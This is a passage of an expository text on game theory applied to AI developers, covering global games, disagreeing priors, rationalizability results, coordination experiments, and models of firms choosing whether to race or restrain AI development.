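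Two laboratories face the Hold and Race payoffs. Each runs a test that gives it a private signal of θ with a small error. A higher signal is more alarming because it means restraint is worth more. Each laboratory considers its own test right on average, and before the tests every value of θ over a wide range is equally likely. The only change from the standard global game is that the laboratories may have different beliefs about the errors. Each assigns probability q to its rival having the more alarming signal, and both know this.

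If a laboratory holds only above some cutoff, then a laboratory exactly at the cutoff expects its rival to hold with probability q. Its gain from holding is

cutoff + q − 1,

which is zero only if the cutoff is 1 − q. The round-by-round elimination that closed in on one half under a common prior now closes in on 1 − q from both sides, so no other plan survives.

| Probability q that the rival is more alarmed | Cutoff | At θ = 0.4 | At θ = 0.6 |
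|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | Both race | Both race |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Both race | Both hold |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | Both hold | Both hold |

Each row has a single outcome, but an observer who knows that θ is 0.6 and only that q is between 0.2 and 0.8 can't say whether the laboratories will hold or race. Izmalkov and Yildiz can make either action the only reasonable one at any θ between 0 and 1 by varying q. This is the same range in which both outcomes were possible under common knowledge.

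The rows also differ in safety. Both laboratories are better off holding whenever θ is above 0, so racing in that range is wasteful. A q of 0.8 removes most of these wasteful races, while a q of 0.2 adds to them. In this game, raising q by 0.1 increases restraint as much as raising θ by 0.1.

Under a common prior, the probabilities that the two laboratories give to the other being more alarmed must add up to one, since exactly one of them has the more alarming signal. If they are in identical positions, q is therefore one half. If both say 0.8, they disagree, and at least one of them is wrong. But if laboratory A gives 0.8 to B being more alarmed, and B gives 0.2 to A being more alarmed, they agree that B's tests tend to read higher. With normal errors, the asymmetric version of the model then puts the cutoff back at one half, so a difference that both acknowledge doesn't move it.

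Low values of q are a plausible worry, because people who work at a laboratory often think that it takes safety more seriously than its competitors do. If two laboratories also each think that the other's tests tend to miss dangers, q is below one half, and both race at values of θ where they would otherwise hold.

More precise tests don't solve this problem. Suppose each laboratory believes that its rival's readings run 0.01 too low, and that all the errors are normally distributed. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the bias hardly matters and the cutoff is 0.53. With a standard deviation of 0.01 the cutoff is 0.76, and with 0.001 it is practically 1. As the errors shrink, a fixed bias becomes large relative to them, and each laboratory can infer more from it about which of them has the higher reading.

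The value of q also doesn't depend on anyone suspecting a bias. Suppose each laboratory thinks its own test is nearly perfect, and that its rival's test reads slightly too high 80% of the time and too low by four times as much the other 20%. The rival's errors then average zero, but each laboratory still assigns a probability of about 0.8 to the rival being more alarmed. That probability stays the same if every error is a hundred times smaller.

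In a large group, each developer's choice depends on the probability it assigns to enough others being more optimistic than it is. Suppose that a limit takes hold if a share k of developers adopts it, that a developer gives up 0.5 by adopting, and that signals are very precise. Under a common prior, the limit takes hold if k is below 0.50. This cutoff rises to 0.84 if every developer thinks the others' evidence errs in the limit's favour by one standard deviation of the noise, and falls to 0.16 if every developer thinks it errs against the limit by the same amount. If only half of the developers suspect the favourable bias, the cutoff is 0.67, midway between 0.50 and 0.84.

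These effects arise when firms choose between two actions. When each firm instead picks an amount and responds in proportion to what it expects of others, the effect depends on how much more alarmed it expects them to be. Izmalkov and Yildiz note that this effect fades as the evidence becomes precise. Mutual suspicion therefore threatens a sharp threshold more than a general slowdown.

A forecaster could estimate q by asking a laboratory's staff how likely it is that their rival's evidence is more alarming than their own. If everyone knows q, the model doesn't have to include further layers of belief. A much more general result covers the case where not everyone knows q.

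### Doubts too deep to observe

An action is rationalizable if it is a best reply to some belief about the rivals' actions, where that belief includes only actions that are themselves best replies to some such belief, and so on. The iterated deletion used in the standard argument leaves exactly these actions. They include every equilibrium action, but they can also combine into outcomes that are not equilibria. For example, when both laboratories know that θ is 0.4, one may hold and the other race because each guessed wrongly about the other.

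Weinstein and Yildiz (2007), in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements*, ask how much rationalizable actions depend on beliefs that nobody could check. They illustrate the problem with a version of Ariel Rubinstein's e-mail game, which is easy to restate with two laboratories, A and B, as the players.

Restraint is equally likely to be worth −0.4 or 0.4, and only A's test reveals which. If restraint is worth 0.4, A's computer automatically sends B a message. B's computer confirms receipt, A's confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 50 per cent chance of getting lost, and the exchange ends when one does. The laboratories then choose between Hold and Race.

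If B receives no message, it considers θ = −0.4 twice as likely as a lost message, so it races. If A has sent one message and received no reply, it knows that θ is 0.4 but assigns a probability of two thirds to its message having been lost, in which case B races. A's expected gain from holding is therefore at most 0.4 + 1/3 − 1, or about −0.27, so A races too. The same reasoning applies to B if it has confirmed one message and heard nothing more, and then to any number of messages, so both laboratories always race.

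If the alternative to 0.4 is 1.2 instead of −0.4, silence means that restraint is worthwhile even if only one laboratory holds. If B receives nothing, it holds. After one unanswered message, A assigns a probability of two thirds to B having received nothing and therefore holding, so A gains at least 0.4 + 2/3 − 1, or about 0.07, by holding too. The same reasoning applies at every later stage, so both laboratories always hold.

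In both stories, after ten messages, each laboratory knows that θ is 0.4, knows that the other knows it, and so on through about ten layers. Yet the laboratories race in one story and hold in the other. The stories differ only in what would have been true if no message had been sent, and by then both laboratories know that this doesn't affect the payoffs.

Weinstein and Yildiz prove that this can happen in any game with finitely many players and actions, provided that every action is strictly dominant in some possible state of the world. They call a player's full set of beliefs its type: what it believes about θ, what it believes about others' beliefs about θ, and so on without end. Two types are close if their beliefs nearly match up to some high order. The theorem says:

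- Take any type from a model with finitely many types, and any action that is rationalizable for it.
- There is then a sequence of types whose beliefs converge to the original type's at every order, and for each of which that action is the only rationalizable one.
- These types come from finite models in which repeated deletion leaves every player a single action, and small further changes in beliefs do not alter the result.

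The proof replaces guesses about what a rival will do with beliefs about what the rival knows. Suppose that θ is 0.4 and that a laboratory would hold because it guesses that its rival is 80 per cent likely to hold. Nothing forces it to make that guess. We can change its beliefs so that it thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the rival is convinced θ is above 1, and a 20 per cent chance that the rival is convinced θ is below 0. Its own estimate of θ stays the same, but its original guess about the rival is now the only reasonable one. We can then replace those convinced rivals with rivals who have ordinary beliefs about θ but face convinced opponents themselves. Repeating this step moves the change beyond any order of belief that an observer could examine. If an action is only tied for best, Weinstein and Yildiz first adjust the beliefs slightly to break the tie.

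The theorem implies that the types with just one rationalizable action form an open and dense set, so an observer with limited knowledge of beliefs can never rule out that only one outcome is rationalizable. But whenever the observer's model leaves several outcomes open, any of them might be that single outcome, so multiplicity, in the authors' words, "comes back in a stronger form". Choosing among equilibria by some further principle, such as picking the outcome that is best for everyone or the risk-dominant one, does not solve this problem. A prediction made this way is robust to small errors about beliefs only if it was already true of every rationalizable plan.

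This is the most general argument that a shared threshold is hard to pin down, but it does not depend on disagreement. Weinstein and Yildiz get the same result when they allow only models with a common prior. They rely on Barton Lipman's finding that, up to any finite order, differences in evidence can produce the same beliefs as almost any difference in priors. An observer who has examined ten layers of two laboratories' beliefs therefore cannot tell from them whether the laboratories disagree or have only seen different evidence.

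The result has less force for AI if the alarming "what if" is very unlikely from the start, as it may be. In the e-mail game, the chance of ten or more messages is about one in a thousand. If a forecaster initially gave 99 per cent to the e-mail stories and 1 per cent to θ = 0.4 being common knowledge, then on finding ten layers of knowledge, the forecaster should give common knowledge about 91 per cent. Weinstein and Yildiz accept this point, but their result is for situations with no agreed starting point for working out such probabilities, which is arguably the case among AI developers.

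The requirement that every action be dominant somewhere is also strong, and Penta (2013) considers it unnecessarily demanding in many settings. Suppose we relax it by assuming everyone is certain that no developer would ever stop alone. The story in which silence means 1.2 is then impossible, and Race is rationalizable for every type. Hidden doubts can still make Race, the dangerous outcome, the only one possible, but they can no longer do the same for Hold.

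### How much disagreement upsets a prediction

Different priors do become essential if the odd scenarios must be improbable from the start. Oyama and Tercieux (2005), in *Robust Equilibria under Non-Common Priors*, consider an analyst who models a situation as a game with known payoffs and worries that the model is slightly wrong. In a nearby game, each player's own prior assigns a probability of at least 1 − ε to the event that the payoffs are as the analyst supposes and the players know this up to order N. An equilibrium of the analyst's game is robust if, for some N, every nearby game with a small enough ε has an equilibrium in which each player expects nearly the same behaviour as in the original.

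Their theorem covers all games except those with certain exact ties in the payoffs. A game it covers has a robust equilibrium if and only if it has just one rationalizable outcome, and that outcome is the robust one. When both laboratories know that θ is 0.6, Hold and Race are both rationalizable, so neither "both hold" nor "both race" is robust. If the laboratories had to share a prior, "both hold" would be robust, because it is risk-dominant.

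In one half of the proof, the original game has a single rationalizable outcome, so players who know the payoffs to a high enough order can reach it by carrying out every round of the deletion. For the other half, Oyama and Tercieux build nearby games in which an unlikely event spreads until it determines everyone's choice. They can do this for different outcomes of the same game, so no equilibrium stays close to all of those outcomes.

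With two laboratories, their construction places each on a numbered link of a chain. A laboratory at link 0 will race whatever happens. The two always occupy neighbouring links, and each knows its own link but not whether its rival is one nearer to 0 or one further away. There is a 1 per cent chance that either of them is at link 0, and each considers its rival r times as likely as itself to be the nearer one.

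Suppose θ is 0.6 and r is 1.5. A laboratory at link 1 thinks there is about a 60.2 per cent chance that its rival is at link 0. Its gain from holding is at most 0.6 − 0.602, which is just below zero, so it races. A laboratory at link 2 assigns the same probability to its rival being at link 1, where it would race, so it races too, as does every laboratory further along the chain. A race is the only possible outcome even though both laboratories think it about 90 per cent likely that they know the payoffs through ten layers of knowledge. With a common prior, r is 1 and the 60.2 per cent probability drops to 50.3 per cent. The laboratory at link 1 can then hold, and the race need not spread.

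What upsets the prediction is a mild and familiar sort of disagreement: each laboratory considers the other one and a half times as likely as itself to be the closer to recklessness. More is necessary when restraint is worth more. Oyama and Tercieux show that an equilibrium stays robust if the players' priors never differ by more than a certain factor on any state of the world. For two laboratories that both hold, the factor works out at θ/(1 − θ):

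| Value of restraint θ | Disagreement at which "both hold" stops being robust |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | Factor of 1.5 |
| 0.7 | Factor of 2.3 |
| 0.8 | Factor of 4 |
| 0.9 | Factor of 9 |

By the same arithmetic, a small chance that a laboratory is committed to holding can lead to restraint at θ = 0.4, if each laboratory thinks its rival is at least 1.5 times as likely as itself to be the one closer to that commitment. The theorem therefore favors neither safety nor danger. The guarantee weakens with more players. At θ = 0.9, five laboratories can be sure of its protection only if their priors differ by a factor of less than 2.25.

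### Rank beliefs

Different assumptions about players' slight doubts can make either outcome the only one, which raises the question of why the standard global game's answer of one half should be taken seriously. Morris, Shin and Yildiz (2016), in *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games*, reply that the single outcome comes from a shared understanding of rank beliefs rather than from the small errors in the signals. A player's rank belief is the probability it gives to its own payoff parameter being higher than its opponents'. They prove that a player has only one rationalizable action whenever there is approximate common certainty of these beliefs, meaning that everyone is nearly sure what they are, nearly sure that everyone else is nearly sure, and so on.

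Rank beliefs also explain the examples above. Let R(x) be the share of its rivals that a laboratory at x expects to be less alarmed than itself. If all those above a cutoff hold and all those below it race, a laboratory at the cutoff gains x − R(x) from holding. So a cutoff must solve

x = R(x).

In the standard game with a flat prior, R is 1/2 at every x, and the cutoff is also 1/2. With the mutual suspicions that Izmalkov and Yildiz study, R is 1 − q. The chain that starts from a committed racer gives R = r/(1 + r), or 0.6 when r is 1.5, which is why restraint fails at θ = 0.6. In the e-mail game, R is 2/3 if silence means −0.4 and 1/3 if it means 1.2, and the value of 0.4 lies between 1/3 and 2/3. In all these cases, R is constant or nearly constant across all types, and the equation has one solution.

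A confident common prior fails this test, because R then climbs steeply with x and can cross the line more than once. Morris and Shin (2007), in an earlier paper with the same title, compare a player judging its rank to a student who knows only her own exam score. A high score might mean she did better than her classmates, or that the exam was easy and everyone did well. If a higher score never makes her think she ranks higher, the game has just one rationalizable outcome, apart from possible ties at the cutoff. They add that their argument extends easily to players with different priors, and they make it without mentioning how precise anyone's private or public evidence is.

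Their formula also covers small groups. Suppose each of five laboratories expects only one of its four rivals to be more alarmed than itself, and all of them know that they all think this way. The cutoff is then 0.75 instead of 0.5. The laboratories can't all be right about where they rank, but the outcome is still unique.

This answers one of Weinstein and Yildiz's points but not the other. It identifies a reasonable condition for a single outcome, which developers can meet while disagreeing. But common certainty involves infinitely many layers of belief, so an observer who can examine only some of them can't confirm it. Even an observer who assumes it still needs to know which rank beliefs the developers share.

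Rank beliefs can be easier to guess after a very large shock. In *Crises*, Morris and Yildiz (2016) study a large group in which each player's return from investing changes because of a shock common to all and a shock of its own. They assume that the common shock has fat tails, so very large ones are rare but not negligible, and that large individual shocks hardly ever occur. A player that experiences a huge change therefore attributes nearly all of it to the common shock. It learns almost nothing about whether it was hit harder than others, so its R returns to about one half, and it takes the risk-dominant action.

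Suppose that individual differences are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05, and that the common part follows a very fat-tailed distribution on the same scale (a t-distribution with one degree of freedom). Developers expected restraint to be worth 0.10, and after a dramatic incident one of them finds that it is worth 0.60. That developer expects about 56 per cent of the others to be less alarmed than it is, and Hold is its only rationalizable choice. If developers had already expected 0.55 and the value rose gradually to 0.60, that share would be about 64 per cent, and both Hold and Race would be rationalizable. A shock can therefore end a race that would continue if equally strong evidence arrived slowly.

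This result depends heavily on the common part having fat tails. If the common part were normal with a standard deviation of 0.05, the developer that jumped from 0.10 to 0.60 would have concluded that it was an outlier and that practically everyone else was less alarmed, so it would have raced. Morris and Yildiz argue that fat tails follow naturally from not knowing how the shocks arise. That fits AI, where nobody has much experience of how large the effects of a new kind of system can be.

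### What Kuhle's developers know about each other

The same equation applies to Kuhle's theorem on openly different priors. In the version of Hold and Race without private signals, a developer with prior mean μ knows that a share F(μ) of the others is less worried. Its R is therefore F, and x = R(x) becomes the earlier condition μ* = F(μ*). Rank beliefs are far from constant here, since the most worried developer knows that it is the most worried. The outcome is still unique because wide disagreement makes F rise so slowly that μ* = F(μ*) has only one solution.

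Above Kuhle's bound, the equilibrium is also the only rationalizable plan, so the result doesn't depend on assuming that developers agree about what each of them will do. Developers that disagree about the danger have no obvious reason to agree about that, and Izmalkov and Yildiz acknowledge that equilibrium has weak foundations when priors differ. The plan is unique because, in games where holding becomes more attractive as others hold, every rationalizable plan lies between the smallest and largest equilibria, and above the bound those two coincide.

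Open disagreement can therefore produce a robust outcome, which small private errors do not. Oyama and Tercieux's theorem shows that when a group's known priors leave a single rationalizable outcome, that outcome is robust. One of the earlier groups of five laboratories had priors of 1.1, 0.8, 0.55, 0.3 and 0.1, and all five held. Ruling out the other outcomes takes five rounds, one for each laboratory, so the result survives small doubts as long as the laboratories very probably know one another's priors to four orders. The group with priors of 0.02, 0.05, 0.5, 0.95 and 0.98 disagreed more widely but had several rationalizable outcomes, none of which is robust.

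In large groups, successive rounds of deletion never quite reach a single outcome, but a few rounds rule out most of the alternatives. With a mean prior of 0.6 and a dispersion of 0.5, 77 per cent of developers hold in the unique outcome. Three rounds, counting the removal of dominated actions as the first, narrow the share only to between 46 and 81 per cent. Ten rounds narrow it to between 75 and 77 per cent.

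All of this assumes that developers know the distribution of priors. Kuhle makes its mean and spread common knowledge, so developers cannot be wrong about their rivals. Such mistakes can have large effects even when the outcome stays unique. Suppose the true mean is 0.6, but every developer believes it is 0.4 and believes that everyone else does too. The cutoff then rises from 0.23 to 0.77, and only 37 per cent of developers hold instead of 77 per cent. A forecaster who knew exactly what each developer thinks about the danger, but not what developers think about one another, would still misjudge the share that hold by 40 percentage points.

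## What people do in coordination experiments

Nobody can directly observe what developers believe about one another, but researchers can use experiments to learn what people come to believe in games with the same structure. Because the players are mostly students playing for small sums, their choices are better evidence of how people reason in such games than of how often companies would cooperate.

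### A currency attack with public or private information

Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004), in *The Theory of Global Games on Test*, turned the currency-attack game into a choice between two neutrally labelled options, A and B. They ran 29 sessions with 15 students in each. Option A paid a fixed 20 or 50 points. Option B paid Y points, a random number between 10 and 90, if enough of the 15 students chose it, and nothing otherwise. The number required fell as Y rose. In most sessions, it was ten at Y = 40 and five at Y = 60.

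Option A resembles Race, and option B resembles Hold because it pays only if enough others choose it. In 14 sessions, everyone saw Y. In the other 15, each student saw only a private signal within 10 points of Y. When A pays 20 and everyone knows Y, everyone choosing A and everyone choosing B are both equilibria for every Y between 20 and 76. With private signals, there is only one equilibrium, with a cutoff of about 42.

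Nearly all the students used cutoffs. An early version of the paper by Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2001), *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture*, reports that 92 per cent of students' sets of ten choices fitted a single cutoff and included no dominated choice. The figure was almost the same whether students had public or private information.

Heinemann's lecture slides, *Speculative Attacks and the Theory of Global Games*, give the average cutoffs. In the table, the efficient cutoff is the point above which everyone would gain if all chose B. The global-game cutoff is the limit as private errors shrink to zero, which is one half in the developers' game (see earlier sections).

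| Payoff from A | Students needed for B | Efficient cutoff | Global-game cutoff | Observed, public | Observed, private |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Fewer | 20 | 33.3 | 26.7 | 29.7 |
| 20 | More | 20 | 44.0 | 37.6 | 41.8 |
| 50 | Fewer | 50 | 60.0 | 52.8 | 55.3 |
| 50 | More | 50 | 64.0 | 53.2 | 57.0 |

Cutoffs rose when A paid more and when B needed more students to succeed, as the theory predicts. But the groups chose B, the risky, cooperative option, more often than the theory predicts, especially when everyone saw Y. Private information raised the average cutoff by 3.6 points.

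Outcomes were fairly predictable with public information, even though multiple equilibria were possible. In the second row, the nine groups that saw Y could have settled on any cutoff between 20 and 76, but their averages all fell between 32 and 42. Averages for the ten groups with private signals ranged from 35 to 47. Outcomes within groups were also more predictable with public information. In the early version of the paper, the range of Y in which B sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed averaged 2.6 points with public information and 3.7 with private signals.

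This is evidence that behavior can be predictable even when a game has several equilibria. The students still had to guess what the others would do, but their guesses were similar enough that different groups settled on similar cutoffs. Heinemann and colleagues found that their results under public information fit a simple rule, in which each student assumes that every other student will choose B with a probability of about two thirds. They arrived at that number after seeing the data, so it may not fit other groups.

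A group's history also affected its cutoff. When A paid 20, groups that had first played with A paying 50 used cutoffs about 5 points lower than groups that had not. One explanation from Heinemann and colleagues is that these students trusted the group more because they had already coordinated close to the efficient cutoff in the first half, when B needed fewer of them. If developers behave similarly, keeping to an easy limit first could help them keep to a harder one later.

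Higher stakes seem to make people more cautious. Two extra sessions paid participants one euro per point for one selected choice from each half, whereas 1,000 points were worth about two euros in the ordinary sessions. With A at 20, the average cutoff was about 47 with public information and 56 with private, compared with 38 and 42 at ordinary stakes. Both high-stakes averages are above the global-game cutoff of 44. This is weak evidence because there was only one group for each information condition, but it suggests that the optimism seen in low-stakes games may disappear when billions are at stake.

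### Better evidence and more trust

Heinemann and colleagues kept the size of the private errors fixed, but Szkup and Trevino varied it in *Sentiments, strategic uncertainty, and information structures in coordination games*. In their experiment, 202 students at New York University played in pairs for 50 rounds. The risky option cost 18 and returned θ if it succeeded. It succeeded if both players chose it and θ was above 0, or if θ was at least 100. The safe option paid nothing. θ came from a normal distribution with mean 50 and standard deviation 50, the same for everyone.

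In theory, more precise signals should have made these players more cautious. The average θ was well above the cost, so players with poor signals should have relied on the favourable prior and taken the risk even after fairly bad signals. As the errors shrink, the cutoff should rise towards 36, the risk-dominant value. The students did nearly the reverse:

| Standard deviation of the error | Predicted cutoff | Observed cutoff | Observed when players also stated their beliefs |
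|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (θ known exactly) | Several equilibria | 22.1 | Not run |
| 1 | 35.3 | 27.6 | 19.2 |
| 10 | 28.3 | 40.2 | 28.8 |
| 20 | 18.7 | 35.8 | 40.7 |

When players knew θ exactly, more than 77 per cent used the efficient cutoff of 18. With nearly exact signals, cutoffs were also much closer to the efficient value than the theory predicts, and players earned an average of 34.5 tokens instead of the expected 23.6. With the poorest signals, players were too cautious and earned slightly less than in equilibrium.

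The evidence for a steady trend is weaker than the evidence that very precise signals help. Among players who were not asked about their beliefs, the cutoffs for errors of 10 and 20 did not differ significantly. The trend was steady among players who were asked, but only 16 to 22 students played at each level of precision. Asking about beliefs also seems to have changed behaviour, since the cutoff for an error of 10 was 11 points lower when players were asked.

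Szkup and Trevino explain the pattern by what players believed about their partners. When signals are very precise, a player at the cutoff is indifferent if

cutoff × (probability that the partner takes the risk) = 18.

A cutoff of 36 corresponds to a probability of 50 per cent, the belief the standard argument relies on. A cutoff of 27.6 corresponds to about 65 per cent, close to the two thirds in the currency experiment, and a cutoff of 19.2 to about 94 per cent.

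Players' stated beliefs support this explanation. Players estimated θ well when signals were precise, so they were not simply misreading their own evidence. But compared with what the theory implies, they thought their partners were more likely to take the risk when signals were very precise and less likely when signals were poor. These beliefs were close to what partners actually did, and optimistic players benefited from taking the risk because their partners were optimistic too.

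Izmalkov and Yildiz showed in theory that beliefs of this kind can decide the outcome, but they derived those beliefs from differences in players' priors, and everyone in this experiment had the same prior. Szkup and Trevino suggest that players expect their partners to read too much or too little into their signals, and that this expectation becomes more favourable as signals improve. They also tested several other accounts of imperfect reasoning, including models in which players make random mistakes or think only a few steps ahead, and found that none explained the whole pattern without strong extra assumptions.

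For AI developers, this would mean better private tests encourage restraint by making each laboratory more confident in its rivals. The experiment offers limited support for that because pairs played together 50 times, which gave them an unusually good chance to build trust. Szkup and Trevino found similarly efficient play with precise signals when they changed the partners every round, but they also note that coordination is generally easier in small groups.

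### A catastrophe with an uncertain trigger

In the experiments described so far, players were uncertain about what cooperation is worth. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, instead studied uncertainty about how much cooperation is needed to prevent a disaster. They divided 400 students into groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to 20 chips. The first ten cost €0.10 each, and the rest cost €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group's total fell short of a trigger point, every member lost €15. Before contributing, the students proposed a group target and pledged individual amounts, but neither was binding.

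With a known trigger of 150 chips, this is a coordination game. If everyone contributes 15 chips, each spends €6 and avoids losing €15. If nobody else contributes, one student's chips can't prevent the loss, so contributing nothing is also an equilibrium. When both the trigger and the loss were known, eight of ten groups avoided the catastrophe. When only the loss was uncertain, and could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten did.

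Cooperation collapsed when the trigger could be anywhere between 100 and 200. All 20 groups that faced this uncertainty suffered the catastrophe, including the 10 for which the loss was also uncertain. When only the trigger was uncertain, groups pledged about 158 chips on average but contributed 77. When both the trigger and the loss were known, 98 per cent of students contributed at least what they had pledged.

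Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then varied the width of the range. Their theory predicts that behavior changes sharply at a width of 15.8 chips. Suppose the others contribute enough that the group reaches the top of the range if one student does her part. Her last expensive chip costs her €0.95 after its €0.05 return. If the range is 10 chips wide, that chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, which is worth €1.50 to her, so she contributes it. If the range is 20 chips wide, the chip is worth only €0.75 to her, so she keeps it, although contributing it would be worth €7.50 to the group. The chip's benefit to her equals its cost when 15/width = 0.95, which gives the predicted width of 15.8 chips.

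The results, for ten groups at each width, match this closely:

| Trigger point | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Students who contributed at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 | 18% |

In the second row, the other six groups each had at least a 30 per cent chance of avoiding the catastrophe. The first and last rows repeat the figures in the 2012 paper, apparently because they come from the same sessions, so only the three middle rows are new evidence.

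Narrowing the range from 100 chips to 20 saved no groups, but narrowing it from 20 to 10 saved several. Similarly, research on where AI becomes dangerous might do little to encourage restraint until the remaining uncertainty is small enough to make each developer's own contribution worthwhile. An uncertain threshold may still be better than none. According to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, groups cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when they face none.

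The members of these groups all faced the same uncertainty, however. Everyone knew the same range, and a computerised spinning wheel picked the trigger at the end. A variation on the game, which Barrett and Dannenberg did not run, shows that open disagreement about the trigger can have a very different effect.

In the first case, all ten students think the trigger is equally likely to be 140 or 160. If everyone contributes 16 chips, the group is safe. A student who withdrew all of hers would save €6.20 but face an extra 50 per cent chance of losing €15, an average loss of €7.50. She therefore does better to contribute, so the safe outcome is an equilibrium.

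Now suppose that five students are sure the trigger is 140, the other five are sure it is 160, and all of them know this. A student contributes a chip only if she thinks the group would fall short without it. At a total of 160, the first five think 20 chips are wasted and cut back. At 140, the other five think the effort has failed and stop contributing. Neither half can reach its target alone, because five students can contribute at most 100 chips. If nobody randomises, disagreement therefore removes the safe equilibrium and leaves only the one in which no one contributes.

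### An AI race in the laboratory

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, presented the choice as one facing two companies in a race. The experiment was completed by 340 people recruited online. In each round, each member of a pair chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also paid more in every round, whatever the other player did. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one. The player in front at the end won 100 points, and tied players received 50 each.

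Only winners and tied players risked a setback that would wipe out their earnings. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

Consider only players who plan to choose the same action in every round, and let p be the maximum risk. The expected payoffs are:

| | Rival always Safe | Rival always Unsafe |
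|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | 59 | 5.4 |
| Always Unsafe | 121.6 × (1 − p) | 68 × (1 − p) |

Both players choosing safe play is an equilibrium if 59 is at least 121.6 × (1 − p), which requires p to be at least 51.5 per cent. Both choosing unsafe play is an equilibrium if 68 × (1 − p) is at least 5.4, which holds for p up to 92.1 per cent. At any risk between 51.5 and 92.1 per cent, both outcomes are equilibria, so the players could either both be cautious or both race.

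That range depends on players ignoring what happens during the race. Against a rival who always plays Safe, a player can choose Unsafe in the first round, then copy the rival, and win by half a step at little risk. When Fernández Domingos and Han add strategies that copy the opponent's last move, always playing Safe is no longer an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels. At 90 per cent risk, the only equilibrium among the four strategies they study is to start with Safe and then copy the opponent.

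In actual play, participants chose a mix of safe and unsafe actions. From the second round on, they chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time when it was 60 per cent and when it was 90 per cent. The planned comparison between the two higher levels found no difference. Participants' attitudes to risk, measured by a choice between gambles, did not predict their choices either.

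Fernández Domingos and Han found that participants were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. In the main analysis, an opponent's Unsafe choice roughly doubled the odds that someone who had just played Safe would switch to Unsafe. In another analysis, which allowed for each pair's general tendency towards Unsafe, the odds rose by only about a third, and the effect was not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. Some of the apparent copying may therefore reflect differences between pairs.

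The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is also uncertain. When both players had just chosen Safe, being one step further behind raised a participant's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This effect was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis excluded participants' first-round choices. For participants who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, the estimate was that being further behind lowered the odds of choosing Unsafe again. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that a lagging company may take more risks.

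Also, a player who loses the race in this game faces no setback, so the safest position is slightly behind a reckless rival. That may describe a scandal or a lawsuit that hits only the leading firm, but a global disaster caused by an AI system would also harm the firms that were behind.

### Players who start from different positions

All of these experiments gave players a common prior, because the experimenters set the odds and told every player the same thing. Testing Kuhle's theorem would require players who disagree about something, can see how far they disagree, and don't treat one another's opinions as evidence.

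The nearest substitute is an experiment by Heinemann (2024), *An experimental test of the global-game selection in coordination games*, in which players have different positions in the game. It is relevant because known differences in payoffs have much the same effect in theory as openly different priors. The global-game solution predicted choices poorly. The simpler Laplacian rule, under which each player treats every share of cooperating opponents as equally likely, did better. Heinemann (2023), the discussion paper of the same title, also reported that the global-game solution did not even predict the direction in which behaviour would change.

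The two predictions can differ when the players are not identical. In the earlier example, restraint was worth 0.7 to one developer and 0.4 to the other, and both hold in the global-game solution. Under the simpler rule, each expects its rival to hold with probability one half. The first then gains 0.2 by holding and the second loses 0.1, so the second races.

The same rule would weaken the feedback in a large industry whose developers openly hold different priors. In the earlier example with a mean prior of 0.6 and a dispersion of 0.5, if each developer expected half of the others to hold, 58 per cent would hold at first, compared with 77 per cent in equilibrium. If developers then saw that 58 per cent had held and responded to it, 64 per cent would hold in the next round, and the share would gradually approach 77 per cent.

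Repetition can replace some of the reasoning that the theory requires. Heinemann and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people rarely reasoned through more than about three levels of beliefs about beliefs. The groups in their own study still settled on stable cutoffs within a few rounds because they saw the results of each round. Developers deciding whether to cross a dangerous limit may not get several rounds to learn from.

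## Two firms that can race or pace

Most of the games so far offer two actions, but real developers also choose how fast to work. They can slow down, watch what a rival does and speed up again. After the heads of several AI companies had called for slower development, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modelled this choice of speed in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. The two firms in their model agree about the danger and care only about profit. The model gives the level of danger at which such firms would restrain each other without government intervention, and it can be extended to firms that disagree about the danger.

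### Speed, safety and disaster

Each firm picks a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any moment. Its capability is the sum of its past progress, so a year of racing adds one unit. Safety, the level of capability that alignment research and institutions can handle, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. There is no risk while the leading firm's capability is at or below that level. Above it, a disaster can happen at any time and end both firms' profits for good. The hazard, or rate of disaster per year, depends only on how far the leading firm's capability exceeds safety.

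Until a disaster occurs, a firm with capability A_i whose rival has capability A_j earns profit at the rate exp(αA_i − βA_j). Profit rises at rate α with the firm's own capability and falls at rate β with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. They discount future profits at a rate r greater than α − β.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two profiles, or complete sets of plans for both firms. In the racing profile, both firms go at full speed in every situation. In the pacing profile, speed depends on where the firms stand:

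- Tied firms race until they reach safety, then advance with it at speed g. If they are already above it, they pause until it catches up, or race on if the wait would be too long.
- A firm that is behind races until it catches up.
- A firm that is ahead does whatever pays best against a rival racing to catch up. It may pause at once, race a little further before pausing, or never pause.

Here the two firms' strategies must form an equilibrium from every combination of capabilities and safety, not just the one they start from. Because each firm's speed depends only on the current combination, economists call this a Markov perfect equilibrium.

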